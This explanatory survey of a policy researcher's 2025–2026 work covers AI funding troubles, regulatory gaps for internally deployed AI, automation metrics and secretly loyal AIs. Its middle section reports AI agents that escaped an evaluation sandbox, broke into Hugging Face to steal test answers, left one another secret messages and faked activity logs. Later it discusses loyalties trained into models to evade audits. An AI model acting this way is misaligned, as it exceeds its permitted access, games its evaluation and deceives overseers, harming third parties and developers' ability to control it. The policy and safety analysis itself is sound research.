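In May 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that the Center needed at least $1.6 million a year and had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several other funders had turned it down. He said none of them could give him a specific criticism, and he blamed a quiet fall in the Center's reputation among people who fund AI safety.

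That September, in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a former staff member put more of the blame on the Center, which they said had hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked certain skills, including technical expertise. Two founding members had left early amid disagreements about direction. The former staff member also thought funders held advocacy to too high a standard, and estimated that advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding.

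It's hard to tell how much the Center for AI Policy achieved. Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices accepted the staff's edits to draft bills, but none of those bills passed. The Center laid off most of its staff and kept a small reserve for reviewing legislation and supporting a volunteer network. It said it would need at least six months of funding, at about $150,000 a month, to restart.

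## Research on company oversight and hidden loyalties, 2026

In January 2026, Kwon and Stephen Casper, his co-author on the 2023 red-teaming paper, published *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which Kwon worked on during his GovAI fellowship. The paper is about AI systems that companies use internally and may never release, whereas his proposals at the Center for AI Policy mostly concerned AI agents that companies were about to release.

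### AI systems that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI system within its own organisation. Kwon and Casper focus on systems that only the developer's staff can use. These often have fewer safeguards than public products, and some are "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. These systems may also have far more access, such as permission to edit the company's code or start training new models. Because they have no outside customers, outsiders are unlikely to notice when they misbehave.

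The paper examines rules that governments passed or proposed by the end of 2025. These are the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. Kwon and Casper find three gaps. It is often unclear whether the rules apply to internal systems. Assessments happen at fixed points or when the company decides something important has changed, while the systems change continuously. Regulators also depend on the company to tell them which internal systems exist.

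| Rules | Is internal use covered? | What prompts a new assessment or report? | What can regulators see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Probably, unless the system is solely for scientific research | A material change, as judged by the company | A high-level safety framework and serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Yes, but "extensive" use has no definition | A quarterly deadline or the company's own criteria | Confidential risk summaries and certain incidents |
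| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | As in California, plus a register of developers |
| Federal bill | Yes, but the ban on non-compliant systems applies only to release | Mainly release; annual updates go to Congress | Code, data and models, if they know whom to ask |

They argue that under the EU rules, a model counts as "placed on the market" once its developer builds it into a system for its own use. But they also say regulators won't get detailed reports on internal models, because those reports are due only when a model is placed on the market. If the first claim is right, the reports should often be due for internal models too.

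This hypothetical case, which extends one that Kwon and Casper sketch, illustrates the problem of continuous change under California's SB 53. Suppose a large developer finishes a coding model in January and wants its engineers to use it. The law requires the company to publish a safety framework, including its own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. The company must also review its risk assessment before it uses the model "extensively" internally, a term the law doesn't define. It tests the model, finds little risk and lets its engineers start using it.

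In February the engineers train the model on the company's code every day. They let it edit that code and later let it start training runs. Each change falls below the company's criteria, so no new disclosure is due, but by March the model can do things that nobody tested in January. The company then sends its quarterly summary of internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services. The summary need not include the test results, and the law gives the office no independent way to check it. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, but this company may not have violated anything. An employee could still report concerns, but the whistleblower protections cover staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude the engineers doing the daily training.

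Kwon and Casper trace the gaps to product safety law, which assumes that a company finishes a product and then sells it. A model that helps write its successor is both doing useful work and taking part in research, so it is hard to say when development ends. Companies also have real trade secrets to protect, and competition pushes them to use their best models quickly, even before securing them properly.

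In California, at least, some of the gaps were political choices. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists changes legislators made to SB 53 before it passed. They removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements, leaving only confidential summaries for the state. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

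The paper compares several remedies, all with drawbacks. Rules could apply whenever a company relies on a system for important work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. That would track the risk fairly well, but regulators would need to trust the company's description. A limit on the total computing power used to run a system would be easier to verify, though it might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Companies could also keep continuous logs for inspectors or share full test results in confidence, as banking and nuclear power firms already do with sensitive information. Both would require regulators with the technical skill to understand the material.

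Kwon and Casper end by arguing that internal systems should meet the same security and safety requirements as comparable public ones. This can't mean identical safeguards in every case, since a company sometimes has to turn safeguards off to find out what a model can do.

Kwon and Casper were building on earlier work, including an April 2025 primer by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, among them Lee Sharkey from Kwon's AI Safety Camp team. The primer is broader than their paper and less focused on law. It sketches a governance framework for internal AI based on how other industries control hazards such as biological agents and new pesticides. The main risks it covers are that companies could lose control of their systems or quietly accumulate economic and political power. SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law after the primer came out, so Kwon and Casper could check similar concerns against actual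 statutes.

### The Hugging Face hack

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models, one of them unreleased, were behind the break-in. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

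This is close to the kind of case Kwon and Casper had in mind, and SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it. Three of the law's four types of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet.

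KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further, reporting that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. That seems too strong, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would deceive it or attack another company. The evidence of deception also grew stronger over the summer. According to Mission Local, METR found in an independent report that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

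Kwon and Casper had warned that regulators might learn of an accident but not of the events leading up to it. The idea that regulators might learn of the accident now looks optimistic, but the concern about the earlier events held up well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had already seen agents going online without permission, and that on-call staff decided at one point not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signs could have prompted an earlier response.

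The paper was wrong, or at least too sweeping, in holding that purely internal systems give outsiders no signals. Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Outside researchers also found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German software wiki, as described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had not told the public about that episode. But in both cases, outsiders noticed only because the agents had reached other people's systems. The coding model in the hypothetical case would leave no such evidence for outsiders to find.

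In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. By then Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's proposal covers conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information, so it would cover something like the Hugging Face hack, but probably not a model that sabotaged research inside its own company. Companies have mostly chosen what to disclose, so the known incidents are weak evidence of how often models escape.

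### Measuring how much research AI does

Kwon's other GovAI paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, came out in March 2026. He is one of three authors with equal credit, alongside Alan Chan and Ranay Padarath. AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better ones. Chan and colleagues want to know how far it has gone, whether it speeds up dangerous capabilities more than safety work, and whether people can still supervise the process.

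The paper's central idea about supervision is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If AI doubles a company's code output and its engineers review only as much as before, the gap will probably widen. It could still shrink if the AI's code has become much more reliable or if other AI systems do some of the checking well. The paper proposes 14 metrics to track these changes.

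| Metric | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | How messy real research is |
| Trials of AI, people and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Results for other tasks or skill levels |
| Staged sabotage by AI | How often the company's checks catch it | Whether AI would try it unprompted |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much supervision AI needs | Bad behaviour by models that recognise a test |
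| Computing power needed for a given result | How fast AI is becoming more efficient | Whether AI caused the improvement |
| Staff surveys | Speed-ups in safety and other teams | Gains that staff misjudge |
| AI's role in major decisions | How far companies rely on its advice | Whether the decisions were good |
| Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing work to checking it | Mental effort |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Errors that get past reviewers | Errors that nobody finds |
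| Real attempts at subversion | Sabotage or deception during research | Attempts that AI hides successfully |
| Number and performance of researchers | Whether AI is replacing staff | Other reasons for hiring or cuts |
| Computing power by purpose | More use of AI inside the company | Differences in how companies classify work |
| Computing's share of research spending | A shift from paying people to paying for machines | Changes in prices or larger training runs |
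| Lists of what AI may do without approval | How much freedom it has on paper | Exceptions and careless approvals |

The spending metric has a simple formula:

capital share = (computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending) × 100

For example, a company that spends $9 billion of a $12 billion research budget on computing has a capital share of 75%. If the share rose to 85%, AI might be replacing researchers, or the company might just be training a larger model. Data on how the company used the computing power would help show which was happening.

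Companies would have to collect most of the data. Staff surveys would be fairly easy, but tracking defects would take much more work because companies would have to record which parts of a product AI wrote and how those parts were reviewed. Outside groups could estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources, and build survey and time-tracking tools. Chan and colleagues also want governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly with figures combined across the industry. They suggest starting with four metrics, including AI's role in major decisions and the breakdown of computing power, which they rate as the two most commercially sensitive.

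The subversion metric would have been useful in July. It would count attempts to manipulate an evaluation even if they failed and hurt nobody, so the Hugging Face hack would almost certainly qualify. The company would also record how it found each incident, what permissions the AI had and whether the behaviour seemed directed at a goal. Casper and others asked similar questions after OpenAI's first account.

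This paper is more careful about test scores than Kwon's 2025 article on METR's time horizons. Chan and colleagues accept that better scores mean automation is getting closer, but say the scores may not show how far away it is. Their own metrics have a related weakness. If AI did nearly every research task but progress still waited for people to choose the direction, automating that last step could speed up research enormously while barely changing the metrics. Most of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened, and a company worried about regulation could understate them. Chan and colleagues suggest independent checks, which raise the same problem of access as in the January paper.

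### AI with a hidden loyalty

Both papers are mainly about the danger of AI going wrong without anyone intending it. In his work on secret loyalties, Kwon studied the danger that people might corrupt an AI system on purpose. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the paper that came out of Forethought's research agenda on the subject, appeared in May 2026.

The paper uses "principal" to mean the actor that a secretly loyal model serves, such as a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model. The model's operators, auditors and users don't know about the loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) describes two dimensions on which cases differ. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects the model's behaviour, and action breadth is how much freedom the model has in choosing what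 to do for its principal. A model would be narrow on both if it praised one company's phone whenever someone asked about phones, and broad on both if it looked for any opportunity to help a politician and worked out for itself how to do so.

The case for urgency rests partly on experiments in which researchers trained secret loyalties into models with downloadable weights. Those loyalties can escape audits that examine only a model's answers. The experiments show that the threat is technically possible, but not that anyone has acted on it. The paper also cites a publicly available frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This example is more worrying because it involves a real product, though such behaviour could also arise by accident. The paper's definition depends on whom the model serves and who knows about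 it, so it could include a loyalty that nobody intended. The case for treating secret loyalties as a separate threat is stronger when someone planted them deliberately.

Kwon and his co-authors distinguish secret loyalties from open ones, such as a published instruction to favour the developer. Customers and regulators can read an open instruction and object to it, but a secret loyalty needs technical defences, and the paper groups research on these into five directions. Its main reason for optimism is that a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. An auditor can compare how a model treats one politician with how it treats similar politicians, a narrower task than searching for every possible bad goal.

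The related research agenda describes the limits of several defences. Questioning a model directly has had mixed success in experiments, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Looking inside the network could reveal that it gives one person special status, but researchers would have to distinguish loyalty from ordinary knowledge about someone famous. Monitoring a model in use could restrict it to small, subtle actions if the monitor is trustworthy.

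Banerjee is more confident about defence in his essay, published on 20 May. He argues that defenders have structural advantages, though he thinks work remains. He focuses on integrity, which means preventing anyone from secretly changing a model, its training data or the systems that train it. This suggests one way secret loyalties may be easier to defend against than ordinary misalignment. Someone has to plant a secret loyalty, and a secure company may be able to stop them, whereas ordinary misalignment can come from the company's normal training.

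The disagreement with Kwon and his co-authors is fairly small, since they call the threat "addressable" in their title. How addressable it is depends largely on who the attacker is. Access controls and records of changes should help against an outsider or a junior employee, but much less if the principal is an executive who can approve the changes and decide who sees the records. Defending against that executive requires people they can't overrule, such as independent auditors, and the weak outside oversight of internal systems becomes a problem again.

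### Guidelight AI Standards

Kwon's work on standards and assessments at Guidelight follows closely from his paper with Casper, which found that companies set many of their own criteria for when a change or risk matters. A shared standard would let outsiders compare those criteria, but it would have no legal force by itself. Kwon argued in 2025 that voluntary commitments were not enough. Guidelight also graded AI companies in August 2026, though Kwon's MATS profile doesn't mention the grades.
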